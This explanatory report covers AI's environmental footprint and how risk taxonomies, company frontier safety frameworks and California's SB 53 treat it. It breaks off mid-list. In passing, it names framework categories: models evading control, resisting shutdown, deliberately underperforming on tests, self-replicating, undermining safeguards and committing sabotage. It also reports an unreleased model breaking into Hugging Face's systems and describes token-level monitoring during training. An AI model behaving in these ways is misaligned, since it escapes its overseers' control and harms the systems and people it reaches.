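# Environmental costs of AI and their place in AI safety risk frameworks

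## What environmental costs does AI have, and what is an AI risk framework?

Artificial intelligence (AI) programs such as chatbots and image generators need specialised computer chips, buildings to house them, and a constant supply of electricity and cooling. Making, running and scrapping this equipment uses energy, water, metals and land, and produces greenhouse gases, toxic chemicals and waste. Together, these make up AI's environmental footprint.

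A separate body of work on AI risk covers what could go wrong, how badly, and what developers and governments should do about it. It consists of lists of harms, management standards, company policies and laws. Some include AI's environmental footprint and others omit it, and much of the difference comes from the purpose of each kind of document.

### The life of an AI chip

Most large AI models run on accelerators, chips that carry out many simple calculations at once. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), mostly from Nvidia, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An accelerator sits in a server, a rack-mounted computer, alongside ordinary processors and memory.

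The environmental costs of AI hardware begin with mining. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) lists the metals in a standard server weighing about 16 kilograms. Most of the weight is iron and its alloys, but the server also contains about 1.4 kilograms of aluminium, a kilogram of copper, 60 grams of tin and just over a gram of gold. Refining aluminium ore leaves a caustic red mud. Copper mines leak acidic water, and tin mining around the Indonesian islands of Bangka Belitung has damaged the seabed and coral reefs. These harms come from metal production as a whole, and AI is only one of many uses for the metals. Manufacturers do not disclose exactly what AI servers contain.

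A chip factory then prints circuits onto silicon wafers in more than 1,000 steps, using about 300 chemicals. The factory uses a lot of electricity, rinses the wafers in ultrapure water and etches them with fluorinated gases, which trap far more heat than the same weight of carbon dioxide. Its wastewater can carry PFAS, the "forever chemicals" that do not break down in nature.

Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026), in *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, estimated the environmental impact of making each of 174 Nvidia workstation cards released between 2013 and 2024. Their model adds an impact based on the processor's area, another based on the amount of memory, and a fixed amount for the circuit board, casing and heat sink. The estimated carbon footprint per card rose over the period, while metal depletion stayed roughly flat. However, nearly all the metal depletion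 in the model comes from the fixed amount, which is the same for every card, so the model could hardly have shown a trend. They left out water and toxicity because they lacked recent open data.

Building the data centre that houses the servers also causes emissions. *Life-Cycle Emissions of AI Hardware* (Schneider, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Google study of five TPU models, estimates that construction's share is low, since one building serves several generations of machines. Data centres also take up land, and the largest sites can cover several square kilometres.

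Once installed, the chip works for years. Some of that time goes to training, in which developers run large amounts of data through a model and adjust its internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training happens in bursts on large clusters of chips. The rest goes to inference, the everyday use of a model to answer questions, write code or draw pictures. One answer takes little energy, but people send billions of requests a day, and Schön and colleagues report that researchers increasingly regard inference as the larger part of the footprint from running AI. *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own, add to this footprint because they call the model repeatedly.

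The main environmental costs of training and using AI come from its electricity use. Power stations may emit carbon dioxide and use water to generate the electricity. Chips turn it into heat, and many data centres use more water to remove that heat. *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use*, a United Nations University report (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), warns that low-carbon electricity can still need a lot of water or land.

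The last stage is disposal. Operators frequently retire servers that still work, and some destroy them outright to protect the data. Recyclers recover bulk metals more easily than scarce ones, which often cost more to extract by hand than they are worth. Much of the electronic waste from AI may end up in poorer countries with few safeguards, according to *UN Scientists*, a notice from the UN information centre UNRIC.

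Engineers divide the emissions along this path into operational emissions, which come from running the equipment, and embodied emissions, which come from making, transporting, housing and disposing of it. For the newest chip that Schneider and colleagues examined, operational emissions were roughly three to eight times the embodied ones, depending on how one counts Google's purchases of clean energy. Cleaner electricity for data centres reduces only operational emissions.

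A life-cycle assessment adds up environmental impacts from mining to disposal, and its system boundary is the choice of what to count. Google's assessment covers greenhouse gases but leaves out water, chemical waste and networking equipment.

### Footprint, indirect effects and harm by AI behaviour

Everything described so far is part of AI's direct footprint. Writers on AI and the environment often discuss it alongside indirect effects, which arise when people, firms and markets change their behavior because AI is available.

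*The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviews 1,291 studies and sorts them into three levels. Computing-related impacts are the footprint of the computing itself. Application-level impacts are the immediate effects of a particular use, such as software that balances an electricity grid. Systemic impacts are slower changes in habits and institutions. The footprint always adds to the burden on the environment, whereas indirect effects can increase or reduce it. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) suggests that better video calls might cut travel and that capable self-driving cars might draw passengers away from public transport, but cautions that such effects are often speculative and hard to model.

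The best-known indirect effect is rebound, the extra use that follows when something becomes more efficient. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that coal use had risen as steam engines improved, because coal power had become cheaper and found new uses. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound, a gain in efficiency and elastic demand. Demand is elastic when people buy noticeably more as the price falls. Suppose the energy for one AI answer halves. If people then ask for 50% more answers, total energy use falls by 25%, and rebound has cancelled half the saving. If they ask for three times as many answers as before, total energy use rises by 50%.

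Evidence on indirect effects is lopsided. Of the environmental studies that Luna Carmeno and colleagues reviewed, 58% dealt with applications and only 11% with systemic effects. The application studies were overwhelmingly favourable to AI, but they tended to cover tools built to help the environment. None explicitly assessed whether AI strengthens polluting industries.

Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues (2026) examine that neglected side in *Tackling "AI against sustainability"*. Their examples include oil exploration, deep-sea mining and targeted advertising. They cite an industry analysis in which AI and digital tools cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%, and argue that cheaper extraction can raise demand. They do not measure how much oil consumption rises as a result.

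Environmental harm by AI behaviour is damage that comes from what an AI system does, or from what somebody uses it to do. For example, an AI agent in charge of a chemical plant might open the wrong valve and poison a river, or a person might plan the release of a toxic substance with a chatbot's help. A useful way to distinguish this kind of harm from AI's environmental footprint is to ask whether the harm depends on the content of the system's output. The poisoning of the river does, but a data centre's power use is part of the footprint because a harmless answer takes much the same power as a dangerous one of the same length.

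Using AI for oil exploration can cause both harm through use, such as pollution from a well that AI helped to find, and market effects, such as the extra driving that follows from cheaper petrol.

The word "systemic" also has two nearly opposite meanings. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, defines "systemic risks" as those that arise from changes in behaviour, organisations or society rather than directly from AI capabilities. The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. A rebound in electricity use fits the first definition, but it would fit the second only if it could be traced back to what the models can do.

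### Hazard, severity, likelihood and threshold

Risk specialists take their basic terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a tank of chlorine. Risk combines the severity of the harm with its likelihood. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) traces this definition to ISO/IEC Guide 51, which many international product-safety standards build on. ISO 31000, the general standard for managing risk, defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects.

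The simplest way to combine likelihood and severity is to multiply them. A one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring 10,000 people and the certainty of injuring ten both give ten expected injuries. Many people would still treat them differently, and some scoring schemes include other factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a scheme that scores hazards from 1 to 64 and considers how long a harm lasts, how suddenly it begins, and how easily people can detect and predict it. A data centre's electricity use would score high on frequency and duration, and low on suddenness and surprise.

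A threshold is a limit that triggers action. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes three kinds by what they measure ("frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose AI):

- A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, for instance a maximum yearly chance of a given number of deaths.
- A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon.
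- A compute threshold is an amount of calculation spent on training.

A developer can test whether a model has a particular skill, so it can use a capability threshold to decide when extra safeguards are needed. This helps with disasters that have never happened, because there is no track record from which to estimate their odds.

### Four kinds of document

An ethics taxonomy sorts the ways AI could cause harm into categories. Researchers, policymakers and ethics reviewers use such taxonomies to check that they have not overlooked a harm. To be included, a harm needs a plausible cause and somebody or something that suffers it, but no probability estimate or minimum size. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, for example, has a chapter on environmental impact.

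General risk-management standards describe a procedure. ISO 31000 covers any risk in any organisation, while ISO/IEC 23894, ISO/IEC 42001 and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework deal with AI. Companies and public bodies use these standards to organise their own work, and auditors can check whether they did. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe the usual steps in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. An organisation sets the scope and criteria, identifies risks, analyses their likelihood and consequences, decides which are acceptable, and reduces the others. The first step is important because it determines which kinds of impact the later steps emphasise. Ziosi and colleagues also note that most of the AI standards date from before general-purpose models and were written for narrower systems.

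Frontier safety frameworks are policies that AI developers publish about their most capable models. They became an established practice with the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most take an "if-then" form, in which the company will add certain protections or hold a model back if tests show that it has reached a certain capability. The company's safety staff and executives apply the framework when they decide whether to train or release a model. The frameworks focus on extreme harms, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes the voluntary tests behind them as aimed at risks of mass casualties or large-scale financial damage.

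So far, only a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of these voluntary practices into legal duties through laws on catastrophic risk. Such a law has to define which developers it binds and how much harm counts as catastrophic, measured in deaths, money or damage to society. Regulators and courts then apply those definitions, regardless of a company's own policy.

The first International AI Safety Report, published in 2025, covered environmental impacts. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, leaving out environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright. They said they narrowed it to complement other assessments, and they did not find that the omitted subjects had become less serious.

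A popular chatbot is certain to use electricity. The amount grows slightly with every request, and the burden is spread over many power stations and many people. An ethics taxonomy can cover this in one line, but a capability threshold has no obvious place for it, because no particular skill of the model causes it. A weak model with a billion users can draw more power than a highly capable one with a thousand, and a test before release would flag neither. The usual safeguards, such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents, would also leave electricity use unchanged.

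## How often do AI risk taxonomies list environmental harm?

The fullest count comes from the AI Risk Repository, a public database kept by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, broke 74 published lists of AI risks into 1,725 entries and sorted them into 24 kinds of harm. Environmental harm, one of the 24, appears in 38% of the lists, slightly more than the average kind of harm. Papers on AI ethics list it far more often than papers on catastrophic or uncontrollable AI.

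### How the repository came together

In April 2024 the researchers searched Scopus, an index of academic publications, and seven preprint servers for papers that mentioned AI together with a word such as "taxonomy" or "framework" and a word such as "risk" or "harm". They also followed up references and asked experts for suggestions, which brought the total to 17,288 records. Software ranked the records by likely relevance, and the reviewers stopped screening when they no longer found anything useful, leaving 9,343 unscreened. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. Experts and users have since recommended another 122 documents, of which 31 qualified.

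Of the 74 documents, 40 were included because somebody recommended them, counting nine early suggestions from experts. These recommendations may have raised the share of documents that list environmental harm. In the first version of the database, 13 of the 41 documents with usable entries list it (32%), compared with 14 of the 31 added later (45%).

Slattery and colleagues included only English-language documents that proposed their own classification of AI risks and covered more than one sector. They excluded papers about a single category of risk, so a study of data-centre water use alone would not count. They also excluded documents about how to assess risks, and the safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are not among the 74 documents included. They did include a few single-theme papers, such as one by Coghlan and Parker on harm to animals.

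Slattery and colleagues copied each risk word for word from its source document, and a coder assigned it to the closest subdomain. Coders could place 1,506 of the 1,725 entries, and the rest were too vague or did not describe a risk. Two documents had no usable entries, so the percentages are out of 72 documents. One person coded each entry, and the team has not yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

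The coding misses some discussions of environmental harm. In the repository's table, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* covers 16 subdomains but not environmental harm, although it has a chapter on the subject. Critch and Russell's taxonomy of society-wide AI risks mentions pollution and resource depletion as damage that profit-seeking developers may allow. Slattery and colleagues quote this passage under competition between developers, and the table does not list the taxonomy under environmental harm either. Each entry can have only one subdomain, so a passing mention of the environment is easily coded under another one.

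### A common heading with few entries

The table below compares environmental harm with six other subdomains.

| Subdomain | Share of documents | Share of entries |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 6% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 60% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 49% | 7% |
| Environmental harm | 38% | 4% |
| AI possessing dangerous capabilities | 26% | 5% |
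| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 3% |
| AI welfare and rights | 3% | under 1% |

Environmental harm appears in 27 of the 72 documents (about 38%), which ranks it ninth of the 24 subdomains. The average subdomain appears in about 35% of documents, and a typical document covers only eight subdomains, so it is hard to call environmental harm neglected in this literature as a whole.

Dangerous capabilities could easily have appeared more often than environmental harm if Slattery and colleagues had drawn the boundaries between subdomains differently. They originally had one subdomain for AI systems that pursue their own goals, and split off dangerous capabilities late in the process. A paper that warns of terrorists using AI to design a virus may also fall under cyberattacks and weapons, which 60% of the documents cover. Multi-agent risks, which arise when AI systems interact with one another, and AI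 welfare are so rare that no plausible change to the boundaries would bring them close to environmental harm.

The repository's larger groupings can also overstate environmental coverage. Its "socioeconomic and environmental" domain appears in 77% of documents, twice the share that cover environmental harm, because the domain also includes inequality, concentrated power, competition and weak governance. Slattery and colleagues give this domain as an example of a subject that new taxonomies keep duplicating.

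Most documents that list environmental harm give it little space. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the database, shows 49 entries in the subdomain, from 27 documents. Nineteen of the documents have just one entry each. Abercrombie and colleagues' taxonomy of harms from AI and automation has nine, and the paper on harm to animals has eight.

Some of these entries have little to do with AI's environmental footprint. Coghlan and Parker's paper includes harms that people inflict on purpose. Another of the 27 documents, by Tang and colleagues, covers the danger, among others, that AI agents carrying out scientific experiments will damage the natural environment. That damage would come from the AI's behaviour rather than its footprint. The 38% therefore counts documents that mention either kind of harm.

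Counting headings shows how many authors thought a harm worth listing, but not how likely or serious it is, and Slattery and colleagues recorded neither. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed experts, who put the chance of catastrophic environmental harm above 10% even with practical precautions. Readers could not infer that estimate from the frequency table. A low count also does not prove neglect. Authors may leave a harm out because they forgot it, consider it minor, or are writing about something else.

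### Ethics papers and safety papers

The repository includes a grid showing which subdomains each document covers. Among the ethics documents, all three taxonomies by Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind list environmental harm. So do Shelby and colleagues' taxonomy of harms from algorithms, Solaiman and colleagues' guide to evaluating the social impact of generative AI, and Hagendorff's review of the ethics of generative AI. Stahl and Eke's paper on the ethics of ChatGPT covers just two subdomains, one of which is environmental harm.

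Several well-known safety documents are blank in that column:

- Critch and Russell's taxonomy, despite its remark on pollution
- Hendrycks and colleagues' overview of catastrophic AI risks
- Shevlane and colleagues' proposal for testing models for extreme risks
- Ji and colleagues' survey of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend
- Anwar and colleagues' list of open problems in making language models safe
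- the risk management framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, which the grid lists under the name Tse.

Seven sources on the safety side are exceptions. Two are early editions of the International AI Safety Report, the 2024 interim report and the 2025 full report. The others are Uuk and colleagues' taxonomy of systemic risks, Gipiškis and colleagues' catalogue of risk sources for standards writers, Chin's analysis of catastrophic risks, a UK Government Office for Science report on frontier AI, and a paper by Leech and colleagues on ten hard problems in AI.

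The grouping below is a rough judgement based on title and subject, because Slattery and colleagues do not divide the documents into schools. The ethics group contains works on AI ethics and social harms. The safety group contains works on catastrophic risk, loss of control, alignment, and frontier or general-purpose AI. The rest are mostly technical surveys, test suites and governance frameworks.

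| Group | Documents | List environmental harm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics and social harms | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| Safety and advanced AI | 23 | 7 | 30% |
| Everything else | 32 | 8 | 25% |

Ethics papers are much more likely than safety papers to list environmental harm, but safety papers are no less likely to list it than the remaining documents. Among those remaining documents, the coders recorded the US standards institute's profile of generative AI risks as listing environmental harm, but not two chatbot test suites from the industry group MLCommons.

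The safety figure depends heavily on how the documents are grouped. Five of the seven safety documents that list environmental harm (the two International AI Safety Reports, Uuk, Gipiškis and Leech) could just as well count as general surveys. Moving them to that group would leave two of 18 safety documents listing it, or 11%. The ethics group is also imperfect, because it includes three overlapping papers from Weidinger's team. It also has five documents coded as not listing environmental harm, and one of them, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, should probably have been coded as listing it.

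The documents' breadth explains part of the pattern. The seven safety documents that list environmental harm cover an average of 12 subdomains, while the 16 that omit it average fewer than six. Shevlane and colleagues cover only two, both about dangerous capabilities and their misuse, so their omission of environmental harm tells us little about their view of it. The omission is more striking in Anwar and colleagues' paper, which covers 11 subdomains, including inequality and the concentration of power, but the grid cannot show whether they considered environmental harm and rejected it.

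### Where the heading came from

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, is an influential early statement of the concern. They urged the builders of language models to weigh environmental and financial costs first. They also questioned the fairness of building ever larger English models when people in the Maldives, who may lose their islands to rising seas, gain little from them. The paper is not one of the repository's 74 documents.

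Later that year, Weidinger and colleagues included environmental costs in a broad taxonomy of harms from language models. The text in PromptRiskDB lists energy demand, carbon emissions and the fresh water used to cool data centres, under the heading "Automation, Access and Environmental Harms".

Their revised taxonomy of 2022 separated four sources of environmental impact:

1. the energy for training and running a model
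2. emissions from applications that use the model
3. changes in people's behaviour
4. the metals and other materials in the hardware.

According to the entry in PromptRiskDB, Weidinger and colleagues expected the second and third to matter more for carbon dioxide emissions than the first, and to be harder to measure. They also labelled each harm in the taxonomy as observed or anticipated. Environmental harm was the only one in its group labelled as observed. The other three, on jobs and inequality, creative work, and unequal access to AI, were labelled as anticipated.

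Slattery and colleagues started from this 2022 taxonomy because it was comprehensive and because researchers often cited it and its companion papers. They tried to fit entries from the database under its headings and added new headings for entries that did not fit. Among those entries, the most common topics were failures of AI safety, security weaknesses, and competition or poor governance. Slattery and colleagues had to add headings for dangerous capabilities and AI welfare, but the 2022 taxonomy already had one for environmental harm.

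The repository's heading is narrower than Weidinger and colleagues' original. Its short definition gives data-centre energy and the materials and carbon footprint of hardware as examples. A longer description includes one sentence on emissions from AI applications but doesn't mention changes in people's behaviour. Weidinger and colleagues thought these indirect effects would matter most.

This history also weakens the 38% as evidence, because the 27 documents are not independent of one another. Three come from Weidinger's team and two from the International AI Safety Report. Weidinger and colleagues' 2021 paper had 1,106 Google Scholar citations by November 2025, more than any other taxonomy in the collection, so later authors could easily have borrowed from its list. Some surely considered the evidence for themselves, but the frequency table does not distinguish them from those who copied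 a heading.

### Blaming the model

Slattery and colleagues also coded each entry for its cause, recording who or what brings the harm about, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after the AI system's release. They followed the wording of the original documents. For environmental harm, the results were:

- **Cause:** AI 46%, humans 29%, other or unclear 25%
- **Intent:** unintentional 67%, intentional 10%, other or unclear 23%
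- **Timing:** after release 38%, before release 15%, both or unclear 46%.

The timing makes sense, since both training and everyday use take electricity. The attribution to AI is odd, because the repository defines it as meaning that the harm results from "a decision or action made by an AI system", yet people decide to train models, choose sites for data centres and sign contracts with gas-fired power stations. In each of the other five subdomains of the socioeconomic and environmental domain, the most common cause is human.

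The coders probably recorded AI as the cause because of how the sources were worded. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2021 that large models "have the potential to create significant environmental costs", which makes the model the subject of the sentence. The 2025 International AI Safety Report was coded the same way, and its entry in PromptRiskDB describes general-purpose AI as a growing contributor to environmental impacts. If either team had written that companies burn fuel to train models, the coders could have recorded humans as the cause of the same harm.

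During the design of the coding scheme, an expert warned about this kind of confusion, pointing out that people use guns to kill but guns are not actors. In response, the team changed the label "Actor" to "Entity" but kept the reference to an AI system's decisions or actions.

"Unintentional" is also an awkward fit. Under the scheme, a harm is intentional if it is an expected result of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. Companies that order thousands of chips expect them to use a lot of electricity. They may regret the resulting emissions, but they accept them as part of the project. Read literally, the definition would class much of AI's footprint as intentional, although companies rarely build data centres in order to pollute.

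These causal codes could mislead a regulator. Slattery and colleagues suggest using them to choose remedies, such as training requirements for risks from human decisions and technical standards for risks from AI actions. A technical standard could limit the energy a model uses per answer, but it would not cover decisions about where to build data centers, how to power them or when to replace their hardware, which also determine the environmental footprint.

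### AI laws and policies

The repository mostly shows what researchers list. A related project looks at what lawmakers and other public bodies write, using AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations and standards from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) tried using a language model to compare more than 950 of these documents with the repository's 24 subdomains. The collection has since grown, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's current *AI Governance Map* covers over 1,000 documents as they stood on 23 March 2026.

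The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that environmental harm is one of the five subdomains that official documents about AI cover least often. The others are AI welfare, multi-agent risks, the devaluation of human work and creativity, and the concentration of power. Security weaknesses, unreliable systems, privacy and lack of transparency are among the most widely covered. Environmental harm is thus fairly common in researchers' lists but rare in official documents. The same is true of the concentration of power, which appears in 41% of the repository's taxonomies.

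The ranking should be treated with some caution because a language model assessed the documents. According to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, the pilot compared five models with six human reviewers on only six documents. A fuller validation study is still under way. The MIT researchers have found that the model overstates how well documents cover a risk when they contain governance language. In an earlier analysis, they concluded that the model had applied "governance failure" so inaccurately that they could not trust the category's high ranking.

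That bias adds false hits, so it would not by itself make environmental coverage look too low, but it could push other subdomains up the ranking. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's earlier analysis also mislabels environmental harm as subdomain 3.2. In the repository, environmental harm is 6.6, and 3.2 is "pollution of information ecosystem", meaning the spread of unreliable content. The newer page is the safer source because it gives the name without a number.

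AGORA also covers the United States much more heavily than other countries. *Introducing AGORA* describes the dataset's coverage of US federal law as especially thorough, and most of the documents in the MIT analysis are federal government texts, including many proposals that are not in force. A ranking based on European or Chinese documents might differ considerably.

Finally, AGORA collects documents that directly address AI. It would normally leave out rules that may apply to the AI industry without mentioning it, such as a clean-air law that limits a power station's emissions or a permit that caps a factory's use of river water. Environmental harm can therefore rank near the bottom in AI-specific documents even where general law already covers part of it.

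## Do frontier safety frameworks and catastrophic-risk laws cover it?

Frontier safety frameworks and catastrophic-risk laws almost never cover AI's environmental footprint. The leading developers' frameworks have no threshold for electricity, water or emissions, and California's law on catastrophic AI risk defines such risks in a way that excludes all three. Environmental harm caused by an AI system's behaviour can count, but usually only if it results from a weapon, a cyberattack or a system escaping control, and only if enough people or property suffer. The European Union goes furthest, with a code of practice for the most capable models that lists the environment among the subjects for developers to consider, though not among the four risks that every signatory must assess.

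### What the developers track

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds, each with its own safeguards. An AI system reaches one of them if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- stand in for the few experts who could develop new weapons of this kind
- carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, in a setting where people rely on it heavily and give it access to sensitive assets
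- automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security.

None of these is about the resources a model uses. The policy does mention energy, but as an example of a field where very fast research could upset the global balance of power. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the newest in early December.

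Anthropic uses the term catastrophe for the gravest harms that advanced AI might do, without specifying a number of deaths or dollars. Its examples are existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". An ecological collapse could fit that description. In practice, though, the company bases its tests on the four thresholds, which would cover a collapse only if a weapon, sabotage or runaway research led to it. Anthropic adds that it also considers other risks important and deals with them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

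OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also names five research categories that could lead to severe harm but do not yet qualify for tracking: long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, the undermining of safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks.

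At the same time, OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework. It now handles persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations into misuse. A subject's absence from the framework therefore does not prove that OpenAI ignores it.

OpenAI is replacing this framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the decision in August, after one of the company's unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had also concluded that another model, Astra, might have reached its "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI was still applying the old framework on 1 September, when it confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached that threshold.

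Both reasons for the rewrite concern what models do, but one of the new safeguards also affects AI's environmental footprint. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now requires monitoring of every token (a fragment of text) during reinforcement learning on its most capable models, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed. More computing generally uses more electricity, so a safety measure can increase the footprint, and a framework that tracks only capabilities would not record the increase. The monitoring could still prevent far more harm than its electricity use causes.

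The third large developer, Google DeepMind, addresses "severe risks that may arise from the high-impact capabilities" of its models. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. An assessment of the previous version by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, lists five areas:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons
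- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- the automation of AI research
- misalignment, for which the company looks at whether a model could reason its way around human control.

Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that the April update merged the last two. Resource use is again not among them. Google studies the emissions of its AI hardware outside the safety framework, as in Schneider and colleagues' assessment of its chips.

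Companies revise these policies. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and scenarios in which a model resists being shut down, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind expands frontier AI safety framework* (2025). In principle a company could add environmental harm in the same way, but so far the additions have all concerned things a model might do or help somebody to do.

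Other companies' frameworks cover fewer risks but follow the same pattern. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies, and the first common element it identifies is the capability threshold. In their February 2025 frameworks, Meta covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons; Microsoft covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy; and Amazon covered CBRN weapons, offensive cyber operations and automated AI research. None of the three made environmental footprint a category.

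### The companies' criteria, applied to the environment

Anthropic and OpenAI have both explained how they choose which risks to track. Their methods differ, and the footprint does better under Anthropic's.

In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic described four considerations, which it weighs together:

1. The potential damage and its likelihood should both be high. Anthropic sometimes multiplies the two to estimate expected damages.
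2. AI should have a clear role in creating the risk, beyond what other technologies and background conditions create.
3. The scenario should survive comparison with history, so attacks that have rarely done much damage get a lower priority unless AI is likely to change the pattern.
4. Other factors count too, including how hard it would be to see the threat coming and respond in time.

The environmental footprint rates high on likelihood because running a model always uses electricity, so its overall ranking depends mostly on the size of the damage. It also has clear historical precedent, unlike an AI-designed pandemic, since industries that burn a lot of fuel have always polluted.

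AI's role is harder to judge. A new AI data centre adds to the demand for power, and its owner can measure by how much. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whether it comes from a data centre or a steelworks, so AI enlarges an existing hazard rather than creating a new one. Early warning weakens the case for including the footprint, because people can track the problem with electricity meters as it grows, whereas they might not detect a hidden sabotage attempt until it succeeded. However, governments and companies can see emissions rising and still respond too slowly.

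So Anthropic's criteria do not clearly exclude the environmental footprint. More generally, the company leaves risks out because it believes that concentrating on a few will produce better safeguards than analysing many thinly. Its examples of work on risks outside the policy include child safety, political bias, jobs and cyberattacks, but not environmental costs, although it does not present the list as complete.

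Other serious risks have also been left out. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) describes Anthropic's next Risk Report, a 186-page document from August 2026 that concentrates on misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It gives mass job displacement as an example of a risk left out. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found it odd that cyberattacks were not a core threat model, though he understood the argument that they are "insufficiently catastrophic" on their own. If a company sets aside cyberattacks for that reason, its omission of electricity use does not show that it is especially indifferent to the environment.

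Anthropic's policy commits the company to explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks, and in a February report it concluded that its work so far passed "a societal cost-benefit test". A full test of that kind would count environmental costs along with the benefits for science and business. The report's table of contents lists sabotage, automated research, weapons and the benefits of Anthropic's work, but not energy, water or emissions.

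OpenAI uses a stricter method. Its framework covers a capability only if the danger from it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible, as The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains.

AI's environmental footprint is plausible and, in the everyday sense, measurable. But OpenAI wants to measure risk by testing what a model can do, which would not show how much power the model will draw once millions of people use it. Severity depends on the sums involved. Climate damage is arguably irreversible because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, but a river can often recover when a data centre stops taking its water.

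The footprint most plainly fails the novelty criterion, because people could burn the same fuel and cause the same warming without AI. The scale of AI's demand is arguably new, which matters for a town whose grid or water supply cannot cope with a large data centre, but it doesn't make the emissions a new kind of danger. Meta's 2025 framework has a similar test for whether an outcome is plausible, catastrophic, "net new", and instantaneous or irremediable, and the footprint would fail the "net new" part for the same reason.

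Both methods cover environmental harm by AI behaviour better, provided that the harm happens in one of the expected ways. If a model gave a terrorist group the expertise to release a toxic agent over a city, the damage to soil and water would result from a risk that Anthropic and OpenAI already track. A biological agent that destroyed crops might reach OpenAI's threshold through economic damage alone.

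An ordinary accident has no such route. If an AI agent running a chemical plant opens the wrong valve and poisons a river, it has neither built a weapon nor sabotaged anything in a way that makes a later global catastrophe more likely. OpenAI's definition also measures harm only by its effects on people and money, so the extinction of a wild species would count only through those effects.

### California and New York

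California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) turned part of this approach into law in 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Legislators chose this threshold as a stand-in for capability. The threshold is also closely related to energy use, since a training run that large takes a great deal of electricity, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover energy use.

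Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The definition begins with "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage and losses. On its own, this part of the definition might cover deaths from a data centre's air pollution, because "development" includes training.

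It does not end there. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee gives the rest of the sentence, under which the toll must arise from "a single incident involving a frontier model" that does one of several listed things. The model must:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
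- or evade the control of its developer or user.

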